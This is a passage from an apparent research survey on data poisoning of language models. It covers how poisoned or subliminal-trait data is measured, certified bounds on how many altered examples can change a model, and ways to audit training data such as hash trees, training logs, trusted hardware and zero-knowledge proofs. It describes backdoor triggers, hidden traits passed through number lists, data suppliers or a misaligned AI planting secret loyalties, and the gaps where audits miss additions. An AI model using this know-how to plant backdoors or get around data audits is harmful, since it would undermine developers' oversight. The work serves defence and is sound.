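Learned structure plausibly predicts behaviour change better than raw bits do, but this is a hypothesis, and none of these experiments involved poisoned data. The argument for it is that random differences between examples add many bits to a description, while training mostly picks up what the examples have in common. In OATML's experiment, the planted gibberish took many bits to encode, but it taught a short rule, which was to produce random tokens after the trigger.

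That example also reveals a weakness of epiplexity, which measures how much a model learns, whatever the content. A short lesson can have a drastic effect, while putting every answer into the same harmless new format might teach the model more bits than a backdoor would. Finzi and colleagues themselves say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) similarly objects to explaining performance on a specific task with a score that doesn't depend on the task. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, prove that under a common approximation to epiplexity, two representations of the same data can have identical scores even though one allows perfect classification and the other only guessing.

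The toy regression has this problem too. Training on edit A's ten altered rows alone gives 1.9 bits of learned structure, and adding the 990 clean rows before them raises this only to 2.1 bits. But the clean rows raise the prediction on (0, 1), the trigger without the task, by about half. The number of bits shows that the model learned something, but not where the behaviour will appear.

Epiplexity is a tiny part of the total information in a large dataset, and a rare alteration would change epiplexity by only a tiny fraction. The difference between the two datasets' estimates would probably be mostly noise. It seems better to continue training a model of the clean data on the altered examples and measure the area under that loss curve. The definition allows for conditioning on an existing model in this way, but Finzi and colleagues leave it for future work.

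### Number lists with a hidden trait

Subliminal learning is a good test for any compression measure because the altered data looks almost identical to the clean data. In the usual experiment, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) tells a teacher model to love cats. The teacher then continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes anything that isn't a properly formatted list. After training on the remaining lists, a student model outputs "cat" more often when asked for its favourite animal. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the control, in which a second student trains on lists from a model without the trait, and these lists are the clean version of the dataset.

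Gzip would probably compress both sets of lists about equally well, since it only exploits repeated strings. The model that generated the lists is a better encoder because its probabilities depend on the prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) measured the average loss of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on such lists under different system prompts. The table gives averages over four animals.

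| System prompt | Average loss on the lists |
| --- | --- |
| The one used to write them | 0.410 |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 |
| None | 0.523 |
| Best readable prompts found by search | 0.437 |
| Best unreadable prompts found by search | 0.452 |

The lists take about a fifth fewer bits to encode with the true prompt than with the default prompt. Hu and colleagues prove that no other prompt can give a shorter encoding than the true one, on average over unfiltered output. By the same argument, lists from the unprompted model should take the fewest bits when encoded without the trait prompt.

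By the minimum description length criterion, the trait is clearly worth describing. The prompt has about 130 characters, or some 1,000 bits as plain text. If the loss is in nats per token and each of the 10,000 lists has 30 tokens, the prompt saves about 46,000 bits. A short prompt is enough because the model already contains the preference in some form. Lecture notes from MIT also describe these effects as amplifying the model's latent tendencies.

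An analyst doesn't have to know the prompt in advance. SALVE, the search method of Hu and colleagues, first finds a string of artificial token embeddings that lowers the loss. It then has the model put this string into words and keeps the sentences that lower the loss most. In 18 of 20 runs, the resulting prompt named the right animal. Several other methods found gibberish that also shortened the code, so a prompt that shortens the code doesn't necessarily reveal the trait.

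### Scoring examples by likelihood ratio

The same idea gives a score for single examples. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, compare the probability of a response r to a prompt p with and without a system prompt s that describes a trait:

score = log Pr(r | s, p) − log Pr(r | p)

With base-2 logarithms, this score is the number of bits the trait prompt saves in encoding that response. Most responses are unrelated to the trait but still get small positive or negative scores. Aden-Ali and colleagues build on earlier evidence that the log-probabilities behave approximately like dot products between a vector for the example and a vector for the system prompt. Many weak effects in the same direction can therefore add up. The researchers applied the score to preference data, where each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and kept the pairs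 whose better response gained most from the trait prompt. A model trained on pairs selected for Spanish answered in Spanish, although the original dataset contained no Spanish. The selected data also affected models from other families.

The difference in average score between an altered dataset and its clean counterpart would measure the change with respect to one trait. It resembles the projection difference from persona vectors and has the same limitation, that somebody has to name the trait or search for it. Hu and colleagues tested such a search on 25,000 pairs, which they had selected from 740,000 for sycophancy or misalignment. For nearly all of the five models tested, at least one run found a prompt from which another model could identify the trait. On randomly chosen pairs, the search almost always produced generic prompts.

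### The same bits, different students

A trait can be detectable in the data without passing to the student. Hu and colleagues recovered the preferred animals from lists written by two Llama models, even though students trained on those lists hardly changed. The preference did appear in the students when only their token embeddings were trained, or when 16 tokens were added to the system prompt.

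*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the rank used in LoRA fine-tuning matters just as much. LoRA trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and the rank determines how complex the add-on can be. A student trained on lists from a teacher that favoured wolves named wolves in between 1.0% and 50.4% of its answers, depending on the rank, compared with 8.9% without fine-tuning. The effect was weak at very low and very high ranks, and disappeared when training updated all the weights. The LessWrong post *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right...* reports that high ranks need more distinct examples, and that the effect grows with rank when the data are preference pairs chosen by the likelihood-ratio score. Either way, the number of bits in the data can't determine the behaviour change, because that number is the same for every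 student.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the trait in the students' weights. The researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on several kinds of data from one teacher, then look for a direction shared by all the weight changes, since the teacher's trait should be present every time while skills should vary between tasks. The method recovered animal preferences without any labels, and removing the direction suppressed them while barely reducing task performance. But the method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to amplify it and check how the model behaves to tell whether the trait is real.

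### A direct test on poisoned data

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether normalised compression distance, minimum description length or epiplexity predicts the effect of poisoned data. The prompt experiments by Hu and colleagues come closest, but they test whether code length can reveal a trait, not whether it predicts the size of the behaviour change.

A fine-tuning experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would make perhaps sixty altered versions of one clean dataset, in three groups. In the first group, every version's difference from the clean dataset would compress to the same size, but the altered answers would range from random to perfectly consistent. These versions should all change the model's behaviour about equally if raw bits determine the effect, whereas the change should grow with consistency if learned structure determines it.

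The second group would hold the learned structure fixed and vary its relevance, for example by comparing a harmless change of format with a change to the behaviour under test. Epiplexity should not distinguish between these changes, but the likelihood-ratio score should if the researchers chose the right trait. The third group would keep the altered examples the same and vary the clean data, as Clarke and colleagues did in their number-list experiments.

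Each version would need several random seeds, a matched clean control and tests with and without any trigger. Researchers should fix the encoder and the checkpoint before seeing the results, since compression measures are very sensitive to these choices. They could then compare each measure's rank correlation with behaviour change, using the plain count and the altered fraction as baselines. With five seeds per version, this would take 300 fine-tuning runs plus the controls, far fewer than the 1,300 that Luo and colleagues used to predict ordinary test scores.

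## Bounds on what a change of a given size can do

A correlation between a measure and behaviour change covers only the tested alterations, and an attacker can choose a different one. A proof can cover every alteration of a given size. One kind of proof limits how much any change of k examples can affect a model. Another gives the fewest changed examples needed to reach a particular target. The two are linked because, if no change of 100 examples can flip a prediction, flipping it takes at least 101.

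### Group privacy

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training procedures, which computer scientists introduced to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For any set S of possible models, the procedure must satisfy

Pr(D′ gives a model in S) ≤ e^a · Pr(D gives a model in S)

The probabilities are over the randomness in training. The number a is the privacy parameter, which most papers call ε. S can be any set of models, such as all those that have a certain backdoor.

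Altering one record multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^a, so altering k records, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(ka). This property is called group privacy, and *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies it to poisoning. With a = 0.1, altering ten records multiplies the probability by at most 2.7, so an outcome with a 1% chance after clean training has at most a 2.7% chance after the alteration. Multiplying a probability by R takes at least ln(R)/a altered records. With the same a, raising 1% to 50% takes at least 40.

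With 250 records, the factor is e^25, or about 72 billion. This bound is too loose to be useful, because it rules out only outcomes whose probability after clean training is far below one in 72 billion, and nobody could confirm a probability that small by training models. Keeping the factor at 2.7 for 250 records would require a = 0.004.

Developers usually make neural network training private by capping the length of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. A smaller a requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate. This method also satisfies only a weaker inequality, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. For k changed records, the added term grows to δ(e^(ka) − 1)/(e^a − 1). Ma and colleagues point out that under this weaker inequality, an attacker might fully achieve their goal with a finite number of changes.

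Multiplying the worst case k times also gives a looser bound than necessary. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets stronger guarantees by comparing the two datasets directly, with a separate calculation for each combination of added and removed examples. It corrects an earlier analysis that ignored how several altered examples can change a model more than one. The method still requires training many models to estimate how often each answer occurs.

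### Partition aggregation

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a defence that needs no noise, called deep partition aggregation:

1. Split the training data into separate parts. A hash of each example's content determines its part, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Let all the models vote on each test input, and output the answer with the most votes.
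4. Assume the worst, that a single altered example gives the attacker full control over the vote of its part's model.

An attacker who controls one model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the top two answers, no change that affects k parts can alter the result as long as

v₁ − v₂ ≥ 2k + 1

With 1,000 parts voting 620 to 380, the lead is 240. Changing 119 parts can't flip the result, and changing 120 produces a tie, so an attacker has to change about 120.

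Replacing an example can affect two parts, because the new version may hash to a different part from the old one. The guarantee therefore uses the edit distance that counts a replacement as a deletion plus an insertion. If an attacker can only change labels, the developer can hash only the inputs, so that each changed label affects one part. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to networks of linked items, where the difficulty is preventing a change to one item from moving another to a different part.

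The guarantee holds between any two datasets within the stated distance, so someone who has only the altered dataset can still use it. If the vote is 620 to 380 and they know that at most 100 examples were inserted or removed, they can conclude that the clean dataset would have produced the same answer, even for an input that contains a trigger. This shows that the alteration didn't cause the answer, but the answer may still be wrong.

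### Current certificates for images

A guarantee of this kind for one test input is called a certificate. The certified accuracy at k changes is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and for which no k changes could alter the answer.

The assumption that one altered example controls a whole model is very pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model's vote, then finds the fewest changes that would flip enough votes to change the ensemble's prediction. The table gives the number of changed labels that the certificates tolerate for the median correctly classified image.

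| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) |

So splitting the data into many parts can weaken the guarantee. This result depends on the strength of the penalty used in training, and more parts helped when the penalty was weak. With a different type of model and no splitting, some CIFAR-10 images could still be certified against 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training data. Levine and Feizi certified none beyond 500 in their own evaluation. These certificates cover only changed labels, and they are exact only for an idealised neural network with infinitely wide layers, which real networks approach as they get wider.

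Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each model on a random sample of the data and can add noise to the examples. Most samples contain few altered examples, and the noise blurs them. They then bound the divergence between the clean and altered datasets after this randomisation. This divergence limits how far the models' vote can move, whereas the divergences between raw datasets didn't limit what a trained model would do on a trigger.

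On a task with only two digits, 1 and 7, one method certified more than 45% of test images against a backdoor attack that altered 2% of the training data. The attacker could change each altered image, and the test image, only slightly. An earlier method certified nothing useful when the attacker altered more than 0.5% of the data. But a program that always answered "7" would get about half the images right however much of the training data an attacker altered, so certified accuracy on a two-way task has to be well above 50% to be worth much. The newer method also needs thousands of models, and the digit experiments used 10,000.

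### Certificates for language models

Language models are harder to certify because every token influences the ones after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time. All the models then continue from the winning token, and the passage gets the weakest certificate among its tokens.

They also distinguish between changing an answer at all and changing it to a particular harmful one, which usually takes more votes. Suppose 500 models vote 300 to 200 between two harmless answers. Moving 50 votes from the first answer to the second produces a tie, but a harmful answer that starts with no votes needs about 167 to win.

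In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of calling software tools into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each. The median certificate against switching to another valid tool was 249 altered examples, or 0.5% of the data. With 500 models voting, the highest possible value is about 250, so the models must have been nearly unanimous on the typical test case.

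The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the vote loses relative to a single model trained on all 50,000 examples. Running the models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per response instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163.

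The certificates were much weaker for preference data. Ghitu and Wicker split this data into only 20 parts, so the basic vote could certify against at most nine altered examples. Against one altered example, the first token of the response was guaranteed for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model, and the guarantee covered about the first six tokens on average. Against nine, the first token was guaranteed for only 10% to 46% of prompts. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%.

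Pretraining would be harder still. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 inserted documents, the number that was enough in OATML's experiments, requires a unanimous vote of at least 501 models. Dividing OATML's largest dataset of 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens for each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, compared with the 13 billion parameters of the model OATML trained on the full dataset.

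### The lethal dose conjecture

Perhaps a better defence could tolerate many more altered examples at the same accuracy. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit that applies to every defence. Take one test input, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method predicts it correctly with a fixed, reasonably high probability. Then, they conjecture, no method trained on N possibly poisoned examples can tolerate more than about

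N/n

altered examples, up to a constant factor. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the limit is on the order of 100 if the prediction takes 500 clean examples to learn, and on the order of ten if it takes 5,000. The attacker in the conjecture knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples.

Intuitively, if N/n examples are altered, a random sample of n examples contains about one of them, so any sample large enough to learn from is probably contaminated. The limit differs for each test input, which seems right because a typical handwritten 1 is easier to learn than an 8 that looks like a 9.

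Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified problems:

- The examples already fall into k perfect clusters, and the method only has to learn which label belongs to which cluster. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and altering about a 1/k share of the data defeats any method.
- There are m unrelated inputs, and the method has to memorise each one's label. The same relation holds, with m in place of k.
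- Each of k classes forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points. Here learning takes on the order of k/Δ examples and an attack takes a Δ/k share, where Δ is small if the test point lies almost as close to a second class as to its own.

In each case, they had to exclude methods that give the right answer without learning it from the data, such as one that always outputs the same label.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose two data distributions, U and V, require different answers on the test input, and their total variation distance is t. Telling them apart reliably takes on the order of 1/t clean examples. An attacker can make N examples from U indistinguishable from N examples from V by altering tN of them on average. The closer the two distributions are, the more data a method needs and the fewer alterations an attacker needs, in the same proportion. A general proof would also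 have to show that every prediction that takes n examples to learn has a rival distribution within a distance of about 1/n. The conjecture remains open beyond the cases they proved.

If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With n examples in each part, there are N/n parts, and if the leading answer is ahead by a fraction m of the votes, the certificate covers about mN/(2n) altered examples. With 100 parts and a 60% lead, that is about 30 examples. Constant factors still matter in practice, and the conjecture is consistent with results such as those of Mohgaonkar and colleagues, where a single model did better than the ensemble.

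The formula also suggests that a developer can strengthen the defence by learning from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training on automatically varied copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, models then reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so they could use twice as many parts. The certificates roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of traffic signs. This improvement is useful but is weak evidence for the conjecture, because the formula predicts it whether or not a better defence exists.

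OATML's near-constant number of altered documents doesn't contradict the conjecture, since N/n is an upper bound for the best possible defence and ordinary training may be far below it. If n stays the same, a dataset twenty times larger could in principle tolerate twenty times as many altered documents, though ordinary pretraining didn't.

### The least data that can produce a given model

Other lower bounds start from a specific set of parameters and calculate how much altered data is needed for training to reach them. Training converges where the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. At the attacker's chosen parameters, the gradients of the clean examples don't sum to zero, so the gradients of the altered examples have to cancel the remainder. If the size of each altered example's gradient is limited, this takes some minimum number of altered examples.

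The toy regression shows how well this can work. Let an attacker alter k rows, with any features but with targets between 0 and 1. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero and multiplying by the weights gives

(1000 − k)w₁² + 10(w₁² + w₂²) = Σ (y − p)p

where the sum runs over the altered rows and p is the model's prediction on each. The left side is the pull of the clean rows and the penalty. On the right, (y − p)p can't be more than ¼, whatever the features are, so the whole sum is at most k/4.

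Suppose the attacker wants a prediction of 0.5 with the trigger on, at (1, 1). The left side is smallest when almost all the weight is on w₂, and the inequality then requires at least ten rows. For a prediction of 0.5 on the ordinary input (1, 0), w₁ must be 0.5, which requires at least 505 rows. Neither bound can be raised, because edit A reaches 0.502 with ten rows and edit C reaches exactly 0.5 with 505. This calculation captures the fiftyfold difference between the backdoor and the broad shift, which a count of changed rows does not.

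Lu, Kamath and Yu proved a bound of this form in 2023 for linear classifiers with two classes, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses a version for neural networks with c classes. The ratio of altered to clean examples must be at least

τ = ⟨w, g(w)⟩ / κ

or zero if this is negative. Here w is the target set of parameters, g(w) is the mean gradient of the clean data at w, and ⟨w, g(w)⟩ is their dot product. The constant κ is the strongest pull one example can exert. It equals Lambert's W function at (c − 1)/e, which is about 1.1 for ten classes.

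This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so an attacker who has τ altered examples may still fail. It also assumes that training ends at a point where the gradient is zero, which large networks rarely reach. Most importantly, it applies to a single set of parameters. Many models can show the same bad behaviour, and the true minimum for that behaviour is the lowest value over all of them. We could find that minimum by hand in the toy regression, but nobody can search all such models for a neural network.

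Even for a linear classifier, finding the exact minimum number of label changes that flip one prediction takes exponential time, according to *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025), so it is feasible only for small datasets. For larger ones, the paper's method splits the data into parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers, which gives a lower bound on the number of changes needed.

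### Predicting which targets are hard

*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* first appeared in September 2025, and the figures here come from its revised version of September 2026. It asks whether clean training alone can show how hard it would be to make a classifier mislabel one chosen image. It proposes three main measures:

- Ergodic prediction accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the image over the whole of clean training. For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained 100 models from different random starting points and checked each after every one of 40 passes through the data, which makes 4,000 predictions per image.
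- Poisoning distance is the smallest single gradient step that makes a clean model give the image the wrong label the attacker wants.
- The budget lower bound is τ, calculated at the parameters which that step produces.

The accuracy measure is based on the idea that an image whose predicted label keeps changing during training is probably close to a decision boundary, so a few altered training examples can push it across. The other two measures also depend on which wrong label the attacker wants.

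To test these measures, the researchers chose the 50 images with the highest ergodic prediction accuracy and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each image eight times for each of the nine wrong labels, altering 1% of the training data, for a total of 72,000 attacks. For plane images, the attacks succeeded 47% of the time on those with the highest accuracy and 94% of the time on those with the lowest.

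Comparing the two extremes overstates how well the measure predicts attack success. On 200 randomly chosen plane images, the correlation between ergodic prediction accuracy and attack success was −0.144 for one attack method and −0.511 for another. Both correlations are negative, as expected, but the measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in attack success for the first method and 26% for the second.

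The researchers compared the other two measures, poisoning distance and the budget lower bound, for the easiest and hardest wrong label in each class. Each measure was smaller for the easiest label in eight of the ten classes. Horses were an exception for both measures, and the other exception was a different class for each. The values also varied a lot from image to image. The average budget bounds were between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attacks used. These bounds aren't guarantees for the image, because an attack could reach the same wrong label through other parameters.

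Ergodic prediction accuracy failed on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes and only 500 training images per class. In three of four comparisons, the images with the lowest accuracy were the hardest to attack, when they were expected to be the easiest. The researchers suspect that the models had learned too little for their predictions during training to be informative.

The measure also depends on the attacker's budget. For pictures of dogs, attacks that altered 1% of the data almost always succeeded for both groups. At 0.1%, the success rate was 26% for the images with high accuracy and 66% for those with low accuracy. The study leaves out backdoors, on the grounds that their difficulty depends mainly on the trigger, not the image.

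### Worst-case bounds and observed effects

Real attacks usually do less damage than the bounds allow. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on differentially private learners that did not reach the group privacy bound. It isn't clear whether the bound is loose or their attacks were weak.

Ghitu and Wicker found a larger gap. They used an existing attack to poison 10% of the preference data, far more than the nine examples covered by the guarantee for their 20 models. The attack succeeded between 1% and 49% of the time on single models, depending on the model and the subject, but less than 6% of the time on the ensembles. This is possibly because each model trained on only a twentieth of the altered examples, which would matter if the attack's success depends on how many there are. An attack designed to change the ensemble's vote might succeed more often.

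A bound is the right tool when somebody knows how many examples may have changed but not which ones or why. If a company buys at most 100 fine-tuning examples from any one supplier, a certificate of 249 means that no single supplier can change the certified answer, even one who knows exactly how the defence works. The divergences and gradient measures don't provide this guarantee. But group privacy and the basic partition certificate give the same value for every change of k examples, so they can't distinguish edit A from the harmless edit B or help decide which of two altered datasets is worse.

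Observed effects are better for that, and for estimating what a typical alteration will do. They also limit how large a change a certificate can cover. Since 250 documents were enough to backdoor OATML's models, no valid certificate for the same training procedure could have covered 250 inserted documents on those prompts. A failed attack sets no such limit, because a better attack may succeed.

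## Auditing a dataset's departure from its clean version

A certificate that covers up to 249 altered examples helps a company only if it knows that no more than 249 examples were altered. If the company has only a supplier's claim to go on, the guarantee is no more reliable than that claim.

A measure of the departure is an auditable security metric if it meets three conditions:

1. An outside party can recompute it and get the same value.
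2. The value doesn't depend on trusting the person or company whose data it describes.
3. It has a known threshold that means something, such as a number of altered examples too small to change a stated behaviour.

A measure that is easy to audit can still be useless. For example, anyone can recount the rows of a dataset without trusting its owner, but the number of rows predicts almost nothing about the model's behaviour.

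### Who controls the inputs

An external contributor, such as a data supplier or someone who posts on a website, controls only the examples they submit. The developer still chooses the reference version, keeps the records and runs the measurement. An insider with write access may also be able to replace the reference version, delete log entries or learn how the filters work. A dishonest developer controls everything an outside auditor receives, including the dataset, the checkpoints, the code and the log.

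A number that is reliable against one of these people can therefore be worthless against another. A count of rows per supplier is sound protection against suppliers because the developer does the counting, but a regulator who suspects the developer learns nothing from it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a developer who trains on data that breaks the rules and then shows the auditor a different, harmless dataset.

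### Fixing and committing to a reference version

An audit starts with a reference version. For a bought or curated dataset, this could be the last version that passed a review. For a growing web crawl, the developer has to pick a snapshot as the reference.

The version chosen as the reference may not be clean. If an insider altered ten rows before the review, the reference contains those rows too, so the dataset's distance from it is zero. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that people who try to pick clean examples out of a poisoned dataset miss many of the poisoned ones. Two datasets that each pass review can also produce a backdoor when mixed.

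The developer then commits to the reference, which means publishing something short that makes later changes detectable. A hash of the whole file would do this, but checking a single example would then require the whole file. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree, avoids the problem:

1. Hash every example.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat until only one hash, the root, is left.

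Publishing the root commits the developer to every example, because changing a single character in any example changes the root. To prove that an example belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals the example and one neighbouring hash at each level of the tree, while the other examples stay private. In a dataset of a billion examples, this takes thirty hashes, or about one kilobyte.

In the toy regression, edits A, B and C would each produce a different root, but you can't tell from the roots which rows changed or by how much. Two parties who both hold the full trees can find the changed rows by following only the branches that differ. If 250 examples out of a billion changed in place, this takes at most about 15,000 comparisons. Inserting an example would shift every later one, so for a growing dataset it is better to place each example by its own hash. The developer can then also prove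 that an example is absent by showing that its place in the tree is empty.

### Logging every change

After the commitment, a log entry for each change records who made it and when, which examples they added, removed or replaced, and the new root. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing all the later ones. Someone outside the developer's control has to keep a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise the developer, or an insider with enough access, could rewrite the entire log.

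The log should also cover the training run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a signed record can include: dataset versions and their hashes, the rules for sampling from them, the code, the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the hardware, and a hash of the finished model. The signature ties these claims to the exact file that users download.

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson argues for tamper-proof tracking of all training data. He is most worried about secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one person or group and passes this aim on to its successors. The attacker could be a foreign power, an employee, a misaligned AI system or a combination of these.

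Davidson sorts companies' defences into three plans. Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audits its trained models, and tracks all the training data. Plan B leaves out the tracking, and Plan C also leaves out the protection against swapping. Davidson suspects that frontier companies are now at Plan C.

The main argument for tracking is that an attacker who can insert untracked data never has to get past a filter. A complete record also lets the company search the data again after training if an audit of the model turns up something odd. Davidson expects Plan B to eventually be insufficient, and thinks companies will more likely than not have Plan A by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, because AI could speed up the engineering. The note still gives Plan B about 55% of current research effort and Plan A 40%, since superhuman AI might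 arrive before the tracking is ready.

The argument seems right but limited, and the note is labelled as rough and doesn't estimate what tracking would cost. Tracking stops people from adding data secretly, but somebody still has to judge whether the tracked data is poisoned. Davidson recognises one hard case, in which an attacker with access to a partly trained model might use it to design innocent-looking data. A company may therefore want to accept data generated during training only if it has tracked and vetted where that data came from.

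### Proving what the model trained on

A perfect log of the dataset doesn't show that the model trained on that dataset and nothing else. Choi and colleagues introduced the term proof-of-training-data for any protocol that convinces a verifier of this. In their version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. Rerunning everything would cost the verifier as much as the original training, so they combine cheaper checks:

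- The developer derives the random seed from the hashes of the data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, and changing one bit of the data produces an unrelated order. This makes it very hard to find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
- A model temporarily overfits to examples it has just trained on. The verifier tests a sample from each stretch of training and checks that the overfitting jumps at the right checkpoint.
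- The verifier reruns a few stretches and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes this kind of partial rerun.

The overfitting check can reveal that the developer skipped some of the declared data, but not that it added any, because the verifier doesn't have the added examples to test. Rerunning the stretch of training where data was added did reveal the additions in experiments, where the extra data amounted to 5% or 50% of the stretch. But because of hardware noise, two runs on the same data never end with exactly the same weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences. Choi and colleagues say that their method misses small additions and can't detect inserted backdoors, which are the alterations that matter most here.

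Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, get much closer. Their software records every update, with a hash of the batch and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then replays a random 1% of the updates exactly. In their tests, it detected undeclared data with near certainty in amounts that earlier work had found sufficient for poisoning.

How well this works depends on how the attacker spreads the data across updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one of m false updates is 1 − 0.99^m. That is 92% if 250 undeclared documents are in 250 different updates, but 1% if they are all in one. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly, which makes them easier to catch. Concentrating the documents may weaken the attack, since OATML found that altered examples had less effect when packed tightly into batches.

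The practical version also assumes that the developer can't forge the output of a scrambled program running on the developer's own machines. Like every scheme of this kind, it only checks whether the training run matches the declared data, so if that data includes poisoned examples, a run that uses exactly that data passes every check.

### Trusted hardware

A dataset audit can use trusted hardware. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator can't read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip signs a measurement of the software it loaded, and a remote party can check the signature against the manufacturer's key. The sealed software would hash the training data and the finished model and include both hashes in the signed evidence.

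*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation describes the environment at the start, so it can't by itself reveal problems that arise while the software is running. The auditor also has to trust the chip maker, and a dishonest developer can physically tamper with the machines because they are in its own building.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows training on one machine with eight current processors. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and tested only speed, not security. Large training runs use thousands of machines, which have to attest to each other. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording a model's history with trusted hardware, left training across several machines to future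 work.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) applies this to training. The developer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that correct training on that dataset produced the model, without revealing either. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, so the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer or a chip maker.

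A developer could also prove properties of the data this way. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), ZkAudit first has the developer prove that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can then request any function of the data and the model. In principle, that function could be the data's edit distance from a published reference.

The obstacle is the amount of computation, because the prover has to turn every multiplication in the training step into equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one fine-tuning step for a model with seven billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one processor only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. *VeriLoRA* (2025), the first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning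 of large language models, takes up to 249 seconds per step. At that rate, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take almost three days. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four processors, and less than a fifth of a second to check the proof.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base the proof on how close the final model is to the optimum instead of proving the whole training run. In the toy regression, for example, anyone with the rows can confirm, without repeating the training, that the weights for edit A make the gradient of the loss zero. But large networks rarely stop at an optimum.

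In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) audit the model without examining its training data. The developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score on those texts. For the parts of the calculation the researchers implemented, this took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. But a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor's texts contained the trigger.

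*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes proving only random samples of a pretraining run. The developer would publish hash-tree roots for the data, the starting weights and the intermediate results, and the auditor would pick which steps and entries to check. If an error affects 1% of entries, checking 4,605 random entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing it. An error in a single entry would almost always go unnoticed.

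They also point out that a developer could invent consistent records for a run that never took place. They propose that the auditor independently record traffic between the machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise uses network taps to capture evidence, and keeps capturing the evidence separate from evaluating it.

| Method | Largest scale | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
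| Transcript checks (Choi and colleagues) | 124 million parameters for the simulated attacks | 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns |
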